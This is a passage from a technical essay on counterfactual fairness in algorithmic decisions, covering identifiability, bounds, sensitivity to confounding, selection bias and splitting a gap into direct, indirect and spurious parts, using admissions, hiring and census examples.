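The flip share under the corrected rule, which is the proportion of people whose decision would change with their group, is

arccos(ρ)/π

This follows from measuring each score as a distance from its group's mean. The corrected rule admits people who are above their group's mean, so a decision flips when a person would be above the mean in one group and below it in the other. Two standardised normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the positions of a random point in a plane, measured along two directions that are arccos(ρ) apart. The measurements have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). Together the wedges take up 2 arccos(ρ) of the full circle of 2π, a fraction of arccos(ρ)/π.

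| ρ | Her expected score in group 0 | Chance that the corrected rule would reject her in group 0 | Flip share, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 74 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 0 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 65 | 100% | 100% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, one person in five would get a different decision. If preparation carries over between worlds and luck doesn't, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 8 for preparation and 6 for luck, the correlation ρ is 0.64 and 28% of people would get a different decision.

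Monotonicity here means that belonging to group 1 never raises anyone's score. If that holds and the two scores are jointly normal, ρ has to be 1. At ρ = 0.8, about 6% of people would score higher in group 1 than in group 0. So an analyst who uses ρ = 1 should be prepared to defend the claim that the disadvantage is exactly ten points for everyone.

An experiment wouldn't settle the matter either, because each person would still live in only one group even if someone could assign people to groups at random from birth. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, and advised treating them as provisional. Silva points out that an equation such as X = A + U already contains the assumption, because it uses the same U in every world. The statistician Philip Dawid went further and called such assumptions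 metaphysical. Silva takes that criticism seriously but thinks some questions can't be asked without counterfactuals, and whether this applicant would have got in seems to be one of them.

### What an auditor knows when she can read the rule

Plečko and Bareinboim prove the general result in their Proposition 4. Suppose all the background variables are independent, the full causal graph is known, and at least one mediator lies between A and the outcome. Then observational data don't identify either the effect of A on an individual or the average effect among people with the same A and the same observed features. This is because, as in the admissions example, both effects depend on how a person's outcomes in the two worlds are related.

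They illustrate it with the company that paid women one unit less than equally good men. In the original equations, performance was −A + U<sub>X</sub>, and nobody's salary depended on their sex. Reversing the sign of U<sub>X</sub> for men leaves the data and the graph unchanged, but under the new equations the woman who earned 2 would have earned −2 as a man.

They therefore doubt that anyone can use counterfactual fairness to detect bias in practice. They say that supplying the full causal model would require reading decision-makers' minds or gaining access to companies' internal systems. This is a good objection when the decision-maker is an executive, but it is much weaker when the auditor can inspect the decision rule, because she then knows the equation for Ŷ exactly and only the equation for X is in doubt.

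She can therefore work out the decision for any hypothetical score. The applicant has a complaint against the single-cutoff rule exactly when being in group 0 would have raised her score by at least five points. The parties can then argue about whether it would have risen that much instead of about the whole model. If the rule uses only features that A doesn't affect, it is fair by Lemma 1, whatever ρ is.

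### Bounds on the missing answer

When the data allow a range of answers, one can report the range. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, begin by showing when this is necessary. If the causal graph is known and the background variables are independent, the counterfactual is unidentified exactly when the evidence about the person includes a mediator that affects the decision. In the admissions example, that mediator is the score. Leaving the score out of the evidence makes the question answerable, but the question is then about the average member of group 1.

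Their bounds replace the unknown counterfactual mediator with its most and least favourable values. For the admissions graph this gives

min<sub>x′</sub> P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = x′) ≤ P(Ŷ<sub>A←0</sub> = 1 | X = x, A = 1) ≤ max<sub>x′</sub> P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = x′)

Every term in the lower and upper bounds comes from ordinary data. But under either admissions rule, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, because some scores in group 0 guarantee rejection and others guarantee admission.

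Stronger assumptions narrow the range. For example, an auditor might know only that a group-1 applicant got a C, which covers scores from 50 up to 65, and want to know what the applicant's chance of admission would have been in group 0.

| What the auditor uses | Chance of admission in group 0 |
|---|---|
| The bounds above | 0% to 100% |
| Also the overall distribution of group-0 scores | 6% to 94% |
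| Also joint normality, with any ρ | 36% to 64% |
| Also ρ = 1 | 36% |

The second row uses the fact that half of group 1 would have got in as members of group 0. Applicants with a C make up 53% of group 1. If everyone in that half had a C, 94% of the applicants with a C would have got in as members of group 0. If as few of that half as possible had a C, the figure would be 6%. The earlier answer of 36% for this applicant therefore came almost entirely from assumptions about the two worlds.

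Bounds are more useful when the mediator has limited influence on the decision. Suppose the university runs a lottery in which applicants with an A have a 60% chance, those with a B 50% and everyone else 40%, whatever their group. A group-1 applicant with a C has a 40% chance, and in group 0 she would have had between 40% and 60%, so group membership has lowered her chance by at most 20 percentage points.

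Wu, Zhang and Wu turn this into a decision procedure with a threshold τ, the largest difference in chances one is willing to tolerate:

1. Compute the lowest and highest possible effect for each set of observed features.
2. If the whole range lies between −τ and τ for everyone, declare the rule fair.
3. If the whole range lies outside those limits for someone, declare it unfair.
4. Otherwise, report that the data can't decide.

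The lottery is fair to the applicant with a C if τ = 0.25, but her case is undecided if τ = 0.1. I think the procedure's best feature is that it can return "undecided", though it will often return that result.

They also repair unfair classifiers, using a linear programme to find new decision probabilities that disagree with the recorded outcomes as little as possible while keeping the bounds within τ. In their experiments, which included synthetic data with known counterfactuals, the repaired classifiers were fair and accurate, while the methods of Kusner and colleagues either failed to achieve fairness or lost accuracy.

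But certifying fairness in the worst case can leave the university little room to use scores. To guarantee fairness at τ = 0.05 for applicants with known scores, the university would have to keep the admission chances of any two applicants from different groups within five percentage points of each other, however different their scores, which is close to admitting people at random. *PC-Fairness* (2019) extends the bounds to effects along chosen causal paths.

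### Tolerances that hold under several models

Instead of allowing for every possible model, one can list the plausible ones. Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva proposed this in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), where they train one predictor to be approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. Their criterion, (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness, is

P(|Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> − Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

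Here ε is the largest acceptable change in the prediction, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. If a model determines the counterfactual exactly, δ can be 0. Training adds a penalty whenever changing A moves a person's prediction by more than ε under one of the models, and the analyst chooses how to weight the penalty against accuracy.

Suppose the university predicts a final mark equal to the corrected score, and sets ε = 10 and δ = 0.2. The applicant with 65 gets a prediction of 75. At ρ = 0.8, there is a 90% chance that her prediction in group 0 would be within ten points of 75, so her prediction passes the test. At ρ = 0.5 the chance is 73%, so it fails. If the university moves every prediction halfway towards 70, the chance at ρ = 0.5 rises to 97% and her prediction passes under both models.

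The predictions are now less informative, but the decisions haven't changed. Anyone whose prediction was at least 70 still has a prediction of at least 70, so a university that admits at that cutoff has the same flip share as before. A tolerance on a score therefore guarantees little about a yes-or-no decision based on it.

The guarantee also covers only the listed models. Silva later called the work an "early but primitive" example of how to handle counterfactuals that the data only partly determine.

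### Causes that nobody measured

Two features may also share a cause that the analyst left out. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) ask how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could become in that case. Using the law-school data, they compare two versions of a model that assumes race affects both college grades and LSAT scores, and that grades also affect LSAT scores.

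1. Fit Model A, in which the background variables for grades and LSAT scores are independent. Compute each student's residuals and train a predictor on them.
2. Choose a correlation p between the two background variables, and fit Model B with that correlation.
3. Use Model B to compute each student's grades and LSAT score under another race.
4. Convert these to residuals with Model A's equations, as someone who believed Model A would, and run the predictor again.
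5. Average the squared differences between the two predictions. This is the counterfactual unfairness at p.
6. Repeat for other values of p, up to a limit p<sub>max</sub> that represents the most confounding one considers possible.

If Model A is right, step 5 gives zero. Otherwise, the analyst looks for the smallest p at which the unfairness becomes unacceptable and asks an expert whether that much confounding is plausible. The method varies p because no one can estimate it from the data.

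On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise reflects a slightly wrong model and the last reflects numerical instability, so we can learn much about confounding only from the middle of the curve. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from race and three measures of satisfaction. Three features have three correlations to vary, so they used an optimisation method to search for the worst combination.

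Their fair predictors scored better than ordinary predictors at every level of confounding they tried. But the scores aren't quite comparable, because they scored the ordinary predictors by how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change with race.

A prediction may also be counterfactually fair even if the analyst overlooks confounding between two features. Suppose race lowers LSAT scores by four points in total, two directly and two through college grades. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause of grades and LSAT scores might estimate one point directly and three through grades. If all the equations are linear and race is independent of the background variables, the two errors cancel and the total is still four. The prediction is then still counterfactually fair, although the estimate of the direct effect is wrong. If the relationships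 are curved, the errors may not cancel.

A cause shared by race and the features, such as family wealth, is a more serious threat, and the experiments didn't include one. They also didn't vary ρ, the correlation between the same feature in two worlds, as distinct from p, the correlation between two different features in the same world. Kilbertus and colleagues add each person's background variables to the equations the same way regardless of race, which amounts to assuming ρ = 1 for each feature. Covering both problems requires varying both p and ρ.

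### When the graph is only partly known

So far we have assumed that the graph is correct, apart from missing causes, but often nobody is sure which way the arrows point. Researchers can use causal discovery methods to infer the directions from data, but several graphs usually imply the same pattern of associations, so some connections remain without a direction.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, show how to choose features anyway. They sort every feature into one of three classes. A affects the feature in all the remaining graphs, in none of them, or in some but not others. Checking every graph would take too long, so their algorithm looks at the neighbours of A from which a causal path to the feature could start:

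- If there are no such neighbours, A doesn't affect the feature.
- If an arrow definitely runs from A to one of them, A affects the feature.
- If two of them have no connection to each other, A also affects the feature. They can't both be causes of A, because that would leave a recognisable pattern in the data, so at least one arrow must run outwards from A.
- In all other cases, the feature is uncertain.

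A cautious predictor uses only the features that A definitely doesn't affect, while a relaxed one also uses those it might affect. Zuo and colleagues tested both on linear simulations, with 100 random graphs of each size. These are the averages for graphs with ten variables.

| Predictor | Change in prediction when A changes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All features and A | 0.288 | 0.621 |
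| All features without A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1.137 |
| Features A truly doesn't affect | 0 | 1.065 |

The cautious predictor's error is only slightly higher when the graph is unknown (1.137) than when it is known (1.065). Most of its loss in accuracy comes instead from discarding the features that A affects.

If nothing in the graph causes A, the uncertain class disappears, and one can choose the features as if the whole graph were known. Zuo and colleagues apply this to sex in the records of 395 mathematics pupils. In their learned graph, sex affects only study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking. Leaving these features out made the predicted grade independent of sex and raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51. With so few pupils, however, the discovery method could easily have missed weaker effects of sex on other features, and the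 measured unfairness would still be zero because the test assumes the learned graph is correct.

The great advantage of this approach over the others is that it doesn't need ρ, because it never estimates what a feature would have been in the other group. But it can't use any feature that A affects.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, from January 2026, addresses the auditor's version of the problem. Its method resamples the training data many times, runs a discovery algorithm on each sample and lists every graph that fits. It then fits linear equations to each graph, computes everyone's counterfactual features and counts the decisions that change. Finally, it averages the results over the graphs and gives a 95% interval.

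A simulation with 1,000 people and two features shows how much the auditor's restrictions matter. The table gives the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Restriction on the graphs | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A comes before both features | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| No arrow from A to the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

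Two auditors with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with a fairly narrow interval. The interval shows only how much the result varies among the graphs an auditor allows, so she can't use it to check whether she was right to exclude the others.

The method was also used to audit classifiers that predict reoffending from the COMPAS records without using race. The auditors assumed that race, age and sex come before the other features and don't affect one another. For a logistic regression, changing defendants' race from Caucasian to African-American turned 26.5% of the negative predictions into positive ones (interval 24.5% to 29.1%). For a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, the figure was 28.8%, as were both ends of its interval.

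Such precision is misleading if one reads the intervals as the total uncertainty. The researchers used equations that determine each counterfactual exactly to isolate the uncertainty about the graph. Their intervals therefore leave out everything that ρ might change.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* covers both kinds of uncertainty if every variable is categorical. For each plausible graph, it repeatedly draws a distribution for the background variables and a set of equations that fit the data, and calculates the fairness measure for each draw. It pools the results from all the graphs and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of them. On the COMPAS data, it found that African-American defendants had higher risk scores because of factors associated with race but not caused by it, and that being older directly lowered the score.

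More data will eventually settle the quantities that the data can identify, but the draws for something like ρ always reflect the analyst's starting assumptions. A 95% range may therefore exclude values that fit the data well. Only the full range of draws approaches the true bounds.

### When the data leave people out

A university has data only on people who applied. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that this alone can make the usual causal models wrong.

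Most of those models assume ignorability, which means the members of one group would have looked, on average, like the actual members of the other group if they had belonged to it. Randomisation guarantees this in a clinical trial. For law-school applicants, it would mean that the men who applied would all have applied if they had been women, and that their grades would have matched those of the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the same assumption in the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female.

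Suppose the original admissions model holds for the whole population, but only people who score at least 60 apply. Applicants from group 0 then have a U of at least −10, with an average of 2.9, while applicants from group 1 have a U of at least 0, with an average of 8.0. U therefore depends on group among applicants, even though it is independent of group in the population.

An analyst who sees only the applicants finds average scores of 72.9 in group 0 and 68.0 in group 1, and concludes that belonging to group 1 lowers a score by 4.9 points, when the true effect is 10. She estimates that the applicant who scored 65 would have scored 69.9 in group 0 and still been rejected. Matching ranks across the groups gives an estimate of 69.5. The applicant would actually have scored 75 and been accepted, so with either method the analyst would dismiss a valid complaint.

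Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that, on average, halves the time a person can study. Someone who finishes college, takes the LSAT and applies to law school despite this is probably exceptional, and would have done extremely well without the disability. But a model that assumes ignorability predicts that the average applicant with the disability would have been an average applicant without it. A predictor that is fair according to that model treats her as average and so fails to correct for the difficulty she has overcome.

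Silva says he is "puzzled" by this, because a counterfactually fair predictor can reward such a candidate. Suppose that the predictor is a positively weighted sum of the scores a person would have with and without the disability, and that the disability never raises anyone's score. Two candidates score 65, and only one has the disability. She would have scored at least 65 without it, and the other candidate would have scored at most 65 with it. Each of her two scores is therefore at least as high as the other candidate's corresponding score, so her prediction is at least as high too.

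Silva's argument is valid, but it shows only who ranks higher, not by how much. The analyst who saw only applicants also ranks a group-1 applicant with 65 above a group-0 applicant with 65, but she adds 4.9 points where she should add 10. Silva shows that the criterion rewards the exceptional candidate when the counterfactuals are right, and Fawkes and colleagues show that the usual way of estimating them gets them wrong. Silva doesn't really dispute this, since he recommends their paper and agrees that selection is extremely important.

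An analyst can avoid the problem if her data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise she would have to argue that the effects of selection happen to cancel out exactly, which is hard to do. Fawkes and colleagues also provide a test that can prove a model wrong. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the dataset. No model with independent background variables and an uncaused A can give the right counterfactuals if, for some features x that occur in group a,

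P(S = 1 | X = x, A = a) > P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

The right side compares how often members of the two groups enter the data. For women in the Adult dataset of census records, it is 0.475, so women are less than half as likely as men to be included. The dataset includes everyone in the census who meets fixed conditions, such as working at least some hours, so a woman who meets them has an inclusion probability of 1. For the model to hold, her probability as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible.

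In the admissions example, half of group 1 and 84% of group 0 apply, so the limit is 0.59. Everyone who scores 65 applies, and the test rejects the analyst's model. But the test needs information about people outside the dataset, and passing it doesn't prove that a model is correct. Fawkes and colleagues also restrict it to sex at birth, which is close to random in the general population. They don't extend it to race, because a child's race at birth is already correlated with the family's income, education and neighbourhood.

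## Turning individual comparisons into a population-level quantity

Even when the data can't show what would have happened to one applicant, they can often show the average effect over many, because the average of a difference equals the difference between two averages. In the admissions example, the admission rate would be 50% if everyone belonged to group 0 and about 16% if everyone belonged to group 1, the same as the groups' actual rates. The analyst can subtract one rate from the other without knowing which group-0 score goes with which group-1 score, so being in group 1 lowers the admission rate by 34.1 percentage points whether ρ is 1, 0 or −1.

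### How individual effects add up

The earlier sum over people who share the same A and X works for any other set of people too. Let E be what we know about them, which might be nothing at all, or that they belong to group 1 and got a C. The average effect of changing A from a′ to a among these people is

Σ<sub>u</sub> [Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(u) − Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(u)] P(u | E)

The bracket is again the individual-level effect, and the weight P(u | E) is how common people with that u are in the set E. Plečko and Bareinboim prove this identity as part of their Theorem 1, and it also holds for direct and indirect effects. Choosing a different E changes only the weights, because the effect for a given u is the same in every set.

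The table adds up the individual effects of moving group 1's applicants to group 0 under the single-cutoff rule, assuming ρ = 1.

| Grade in group 1 | Share of group 1 | Share who would gain admission in group 0 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below C | 16% | 0% | 0 points |
| C | 53% | 36% | 19.1 points |
| B | 29% | 52% | 15.0 points |
| A | 2% | 0% | 0 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 34.1% | 34.1 points |

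Changing ρ changes the rows but not their total. If ρ were −1, applicants below a C would contribute 16 points, those with a C would contribute 34, and those with an A or a B would contribute −16 between them, so the total would still be 34.1.

### Zero for everyone and zero on average

If the bracket is zero for every u, the sum is zero whatever the weights are. A rule that never changes anyone's decision therefore has no average effect in any subgroup. The reverse doesn't follow, because gains for some people can cancel losses for others.

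This is the reason for the warning from Kusner and colleagues about rules that harm half the population and help the other half. The perverse admissions rule from earlier reverses every applicant's decision, yet its average effect is zero:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, similarly argue that criteria computed from group statistics protect the "average" member of a marginalised group but guarantee nothing to individuals or even to subgroups.

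An auditor can still use the one-way implication to prove unfairness. If the average effect isn't zero, somebody's decision must depend on A. An average effect of 34.1 points means that at least 34.1% of people would get a different decision in the other group, because changing one person's group changes the number of admissions by at most one.

Plečko and Bareinboim build their statistical tests on the same reasoning. To test for direct discrimination, the analyst estimates an average direct effect and its 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, she has evidence that the decision-maker responds to A directly, provided her causal assumptions are right. If it includes zero, direct discrimination may be absent, or its effects may have cancelled out.

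### From everyone to one person

One way to catch such cancellation is to average over smaller sets of people. How small they can be depends on what the data identify, and Plečko and Bareinboim work this out for a simplified causal graph that they call the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into four boxes:

- A, the sensitive attribute
- Z, pre-existing traits that A doesn't affect, such as age when A is sex
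- X, the mediators
- the outcome or decision

A and Z may each affect the mediators and the decision, and the mediators may affect the decision. A and Z may also share an unrecorded cause, so sex and age can be associated without either causing the other. The model assumes the boxes share no other unrecorded causes.

The analyst doesn't have to decide which way the arrows run inside Z or inside X, because by Theorem 9 their directions make no difference to the average effects over everyone, over people with a given A, or over people with a given Z. This makes the model much easier to defend than a full causal graph, and easier still than a full set of equations.

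The table orders the averages from coarse to fine. The last column follows their Theorem 8.

| Who is in the average | Evidence E | Identified under the standard fairness model? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | Yes |
| People with a given A | A = a | Yes |
| People with given pre-existing traits | Z = z | Yes |
| People with given mediators | X = x, perhaps with A and Z | Not in general |
| One person | U = u | Not in general |

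The total effect of A among people with given traits is simply the difference between the groups at that value of Z:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Z = z)

To get the effect over everyone, the analyst weights each of these differences by how common that value of Z is. To get the effect among women, which statisticians call an effect of treatment on the treated, she weights each one by how common that value is among women.

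The comparison no longer works for total effects when the evidence includes a mediator, for the same reason that we can't settle one person's case from the data. Theorem 8 exempts effects that must be zero because the graph has no path that could carry them.

Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if a zero on it guarantees a zero on the other. For example, if the effect is zero at every age, it must also be zero among women, among men and in the whole population, because in this model the average effect of changing sex is the same for men and women of the same age. Without the model, we couldn't infer the average effect among women of a given age from the average effect among everyone of that age.

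However, Theorem 8 seems to understate what data can identify about direct effects. Suppose we know a woman's education and job, and ask how an employer would have treated her as a man with the same education and job. Her mediators stay fixed, so the analyst can look at men with the same Z and X without guessing what she would have studied as a man. Plečko and Bareinboim use this comparison elsewhere, calling it the observational direct effect, and prove that it is more powerful than direct effects averaged by age, by sex or over everyone. The data still can't identify the woman's total or indirect effect, because both depend on the education and job she would have had as a man.

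Estimates from smaller sets are also noisier. If an analyst divides 10,000 people into 100 equal groups, the standard error in each group is about ten times as large as for the whole. If she then tests each group at the 95% level, she should expect around five false alarms even when A has no effect.

Smaller groups also can't reveal a penalty that is offset within each person by an effect along another causal path. In the earlier salary example, the total effect was zero for every employee, so it would be zero in any subgroup. To find the penalty, an analyst has to separate the effects along different causal paths as well as divide people into groups.

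### A firm that favours young men and older women

Plečko and Bareinboim use an invented firm that hires on the basis of sex, age and education to show what the finer averages add. The table gives the chance of a job offer for applicants without a PhD. A PhD raises that chance by 16.7 percentage points in every cell, and 30% of applicants in each sex and age group have one.

| | Woman | Man | Direct effect of being a man |
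|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicant | 0% | 20% | +20 points |
| Older applicant | 20% | 0% | −20 points |

Half of the applicants are younger and half are older, so the average direct effect over everyone is zero, and an analyst who looked only at this average would find nothing wrong.

Among women the effects don't quite cancel. An unrecorded factor influences both the sex and the age of the applicants, with the result that about 59% of the women are younger. Their average effect is

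0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 20 = 3.6 points

On average, the women would therefore have had a slightly better chance as men. The analyst finds the full effect of 20 points only when she looks at younger applicants separately.

The hiring rates don't reveal this favouritism either. The firm makes offers to about 13% of both women and men, because it favours older women and younger men, and each group makes up the same share of its sex.

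Averaging over a narrower group can also show that a decision-maker doesn't discriminate within that group. In a second invented firm, men have a ten-point advantage unless their education level is at least 20, on a scale where the average is 14. The direct effect averaged over everyone is 9.2 points. The firm argues that it is mainly interested in highly educated people, among whom the effect is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim say the firm's claim was accurate. It's a poor defence, though, because the firm does discriminate among applicants below that level, who are the great majority. Whoever chooses the subgroup can pick one that suits their case, so an auditor should decide which subgroups to examine before seeing the results.

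### When the average equals the flip share

People often want to know what share of decisions depends on A, which is called the flip share. It counts gains and losses alike, whereas an average effect subtracts one from the other.

For a yes-or-no decision, let g be the share of people who would get in only as members of group 0, and h the share who would get in only as members of group 1. Then

average effect = g − h

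flip share = g + h

Monotonicity means that either g or h is zero, so the flip share equals the size of the average effect. The average effect is then zero if and only if nobody's decision depends on A.

Without monotonicity, the data give only a range. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the admission rate if everyone were in group 0, p<sub>1</sub> the rate if everyone were in group 1, and b the share of people who would get in either way. Since p<sub>0</sub> = g + b and p<sub>1</sub> = h + b, the flip share is

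p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> − 2b

The people who get in either way can't outnumber those who get in under the harsher of the two conditions, so b is at most the smaller of p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub>. It is at least p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> − 1, or zero if that is negative. This gives

|p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>| ≤ flip share ≤ min(p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>, 2 − p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)

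Under the single-cutoff rule, p<sub>0</sub> is 50% and p<sub>1</sub> is 15.9%. The flip share is exactly 34.1% under monotonicity, but could be anywhere from 34.1% to 65.9% without it. Under the corrected rule both rates are 50%, so the average effect is zero and the flip share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

If the two scores are jointly normal, ρ determines where in the range the flip share falls.

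| ρ | Flip share, single-cutoff rule | Flip share, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 66% | 100% |

In every row, the average effect is 34.1 points for the single-cutoff rule and zero for the corrected rule. A small error in ρ changes the flip share much more for the corrected rule. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.8 adds 20 percentage points to its flip share, compared with about one point for the single-cutoff rule. An average effect is therefore least informative about how many people a rule affects when it is close to zero.

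Monotonicity has to hold for the decision, not just the score. Suppose that being in group 1 never raises anyone's score, but lowers some people's by five points and others' by fifteen. Someone who would score 72 in group 0 and loses fifteen points has 57 in group 1. The corrected rule raises this to 67 and rejects her, though it would have admitted her in group 0. Someone who would score 68 in group 0 and loses five points has 63 in group 1. The rule raises this to 73 and admits him, though it would have rejected him in group 0. Being in group 1 lowers both scores, but under the corrected rule it changes the two decisions in opposite directions.

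Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. In the first hiring firm, being a man helps younger applicants and hurts older ones, so monotonicity is false. The same figures narrow the range for the flip share. Across all applicants, the offer rate would be 15% if all were women and 15% if all were men, which allows any flip share from 0% to 30%. Among younger applicants, the two rates are 5% and 25%, so between 20% and 30% of them would get a different decision. The range is the same for older applicants, and therefore for everyone. Splitting the applicants by age raises the minimum from 0% to 20% without any new assumption about individuals.

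Pearl's measure, which includes the decision in the evidence, also prevents cancellation. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that measures of this kind are subgroup averages too. Among group-1 applicants whom the university rejected, a move to group 0 could only help or make no difference, so their average effect equals the share who would have got in. With the single-cutoff rule, that share is 41% if monotonicity holds, but could be as high as 59% without it.

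For a numerical decision such as a salary, the equivalent of the flip share is the average size of the individual changes, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. It is at least as large as the size of the average effect, and the two are equal unless some people gain while others lose.

### Different people with the same score

Not every difference between group averages is an average of individual effects. The earlier contrast between the two groups at the same score, for example, compares different people. Kusner and colleagues work out the size of such a contrast in their supplement, using the equations

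X = A + U

Ŷ = λU

where λ is a constant other than zero. The prediction depends only on U, so it is counterfactually fair. Now set A to a, and look at people with X = x. They have U = x − a, so their prediction is λ(x − a). If we set A to a′ instead, the people with X = x are those with U = x − a′, and their prediction is λ(x − a′). The difference is

λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a)

The supplement gives the result with the opposite sign, λ(a − a′), which doesn't affect the argument. The difference is nonzero even though the prediction is fair and the difference for any one person is λU − λU = 0.

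The other half of Plečko and Bareinboim's Theorem 1 explains where the difference comes from. If we keep A at the same setting and compare people with evidence E<sub>1</sub> to people with evidence E<sub>0</sub>, the difference in average decisions is

Σ<sub>u</sub> Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(u) [P(u | E<sub>1</sub>) − P(u | E<sub>0</sub>)]

The averaging identity kept the same people and changed the decisions about them, whereas here the mix of people changes and the treatment of each u stays the same. The supplement's comparison reflects only a change in the mix of people, because the prediction doesn't respond to A once U is fixed.

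An analyst can easily estimate this contrast without meaning to, by regressing decisions on group and score. With the corrected admissions scores, that regression would give the ten-point gap described earlier.

That gap is real in the sense that it is the direct effect of the recorded group on the corrected score. Someone who thinks the university should ignore why group-1 applicants scored lower could reasonably object to the gap, even though the corrected score is counterfactually fair.

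### Splitting the observed gap

An organisation usually begins with a gap between groups in its own records, such as a difference in pay. Part of it may be due to A and part to pre-existing differences between the people in the groups. To separate them, write the gap between group 1 and group 0 as

E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]

Using the earlier notation, where Ŷ(1, X(0)) is the decision about someone treated as a member of group 1 with the mediators they would have in group 0, the parts are

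- direct: E[Ŷ(1, X(0)) − Ŷ(0, X(0)) | A = 0]
- indirect: E[Ŷ(1, X(1)) − Ŷ(1, X(0)) | A = 0]
- spurious: E[Ŷ(1, X(1)) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(1, X(1)) | A = 0]

The direct and indirect parts are averages of individual effects, because both follow the actual members of group 0 as their attribute changes. The spurious part compares different people under the same attribute value. When we add the three parts, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the observed gap. Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the indirect and spurious parts instead, because they measure them in the opposite direction.

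The admissions example has no spurious part, because nothing influences both group and score. The figures below are in percentage points of the admission rate.

| Part | Single-cutoff rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | +34.1 |
| Indirect, through the score | −34.1 | −34.1 |
| Spurious | 0 | 0 |
| Observed gap | −34.1 | 0 |

The corrected rule closes the gap by adding a direct effect that offsets the indirect one.

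The parts of an observed gap can also offset each other in less deliberate ways. In the first hiring firm, the direct effect among women was 3.6 points, but the observed gap was zero. A smaller share of the men than of the women were young, which produced a spurious part of −3.6 points.

In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a firm hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But the women who apply are younger on average, because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The indirect effect favours women by 14 points and the spurious effect favours men by the same amount, so men and women are hired at the same rate. Plečko and Bareinboim say this might be acceptable if women leave for other careers they prefer, and unfair if something drives them out, but the hiring records would look the same in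 both cases.

They also apply the method to real data on US government employees from the 2018 census. On average, the men earned $14,000 a year more than the women. They treat age, race and nationality as pre-existing traits, and treat marital and family status, education and work-related information as mediators.

| Part of the pay gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
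| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

These add up to $13,431, which is close to the reported gap. However, the formula in the same work subtracts the spurious part, which would give $16,781. The printed sign therefore probably already reflects the spurious part's contribution to the gap. If so, age, race and nationality favoured the women, and the effects of sex itself are larger than the gap.

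The direct part is the largest. It includes every route from sex to salary that bypasses the recorded mediators, so managers paying women less for the same work may account for only some of it. For example, if women more often work in roles or locations that the data don't describe, the effect of that on pay counts as direct. The estimate assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the mediators and pay. The data cover only people who have these jobs, which raises the selection problem discussed earlier.

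The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on the order in which we make the changes. Suppose a year of education adds $1,000 to a woman's salary and $2,000 to a man's, and being a man instead of a woman raises education from 14 years to 16. If we change the employer's treatment first, the direct effect is $14,000 and the indirect effect is $4,000. If we change education first, the direct effect is $16,000 and the indirect effect is $2,000. The total is $18,000 either way. Plečko and Bareinboim average the two orders, which here gives $15,000 and $3,000, and use such averages for the census figures. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but an analyst should report both splits if they differ much.

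### What the parts mean in law

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the parts to the two main doctrines of US discrimination law. They associate disparate treatment with the direct part, and disparate impact with the indirect and spurious parts, except where an employer can defend them as a business necessity. In the census example, the analyst decides that differences due to age, race and nationality are acceptable. She then tests the direct and indirect parts and finds evidence that both disadvantage women.

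An analyst using the basic procedure has to accept or reject all the mediators together. This is awkward for the census data, because an employer might well justify paying more for education but could hardly justify paying married people more. To judge the mediators separately, the analyst would need to split the indirect effect further, which requires knowing how the mediators affect one another.

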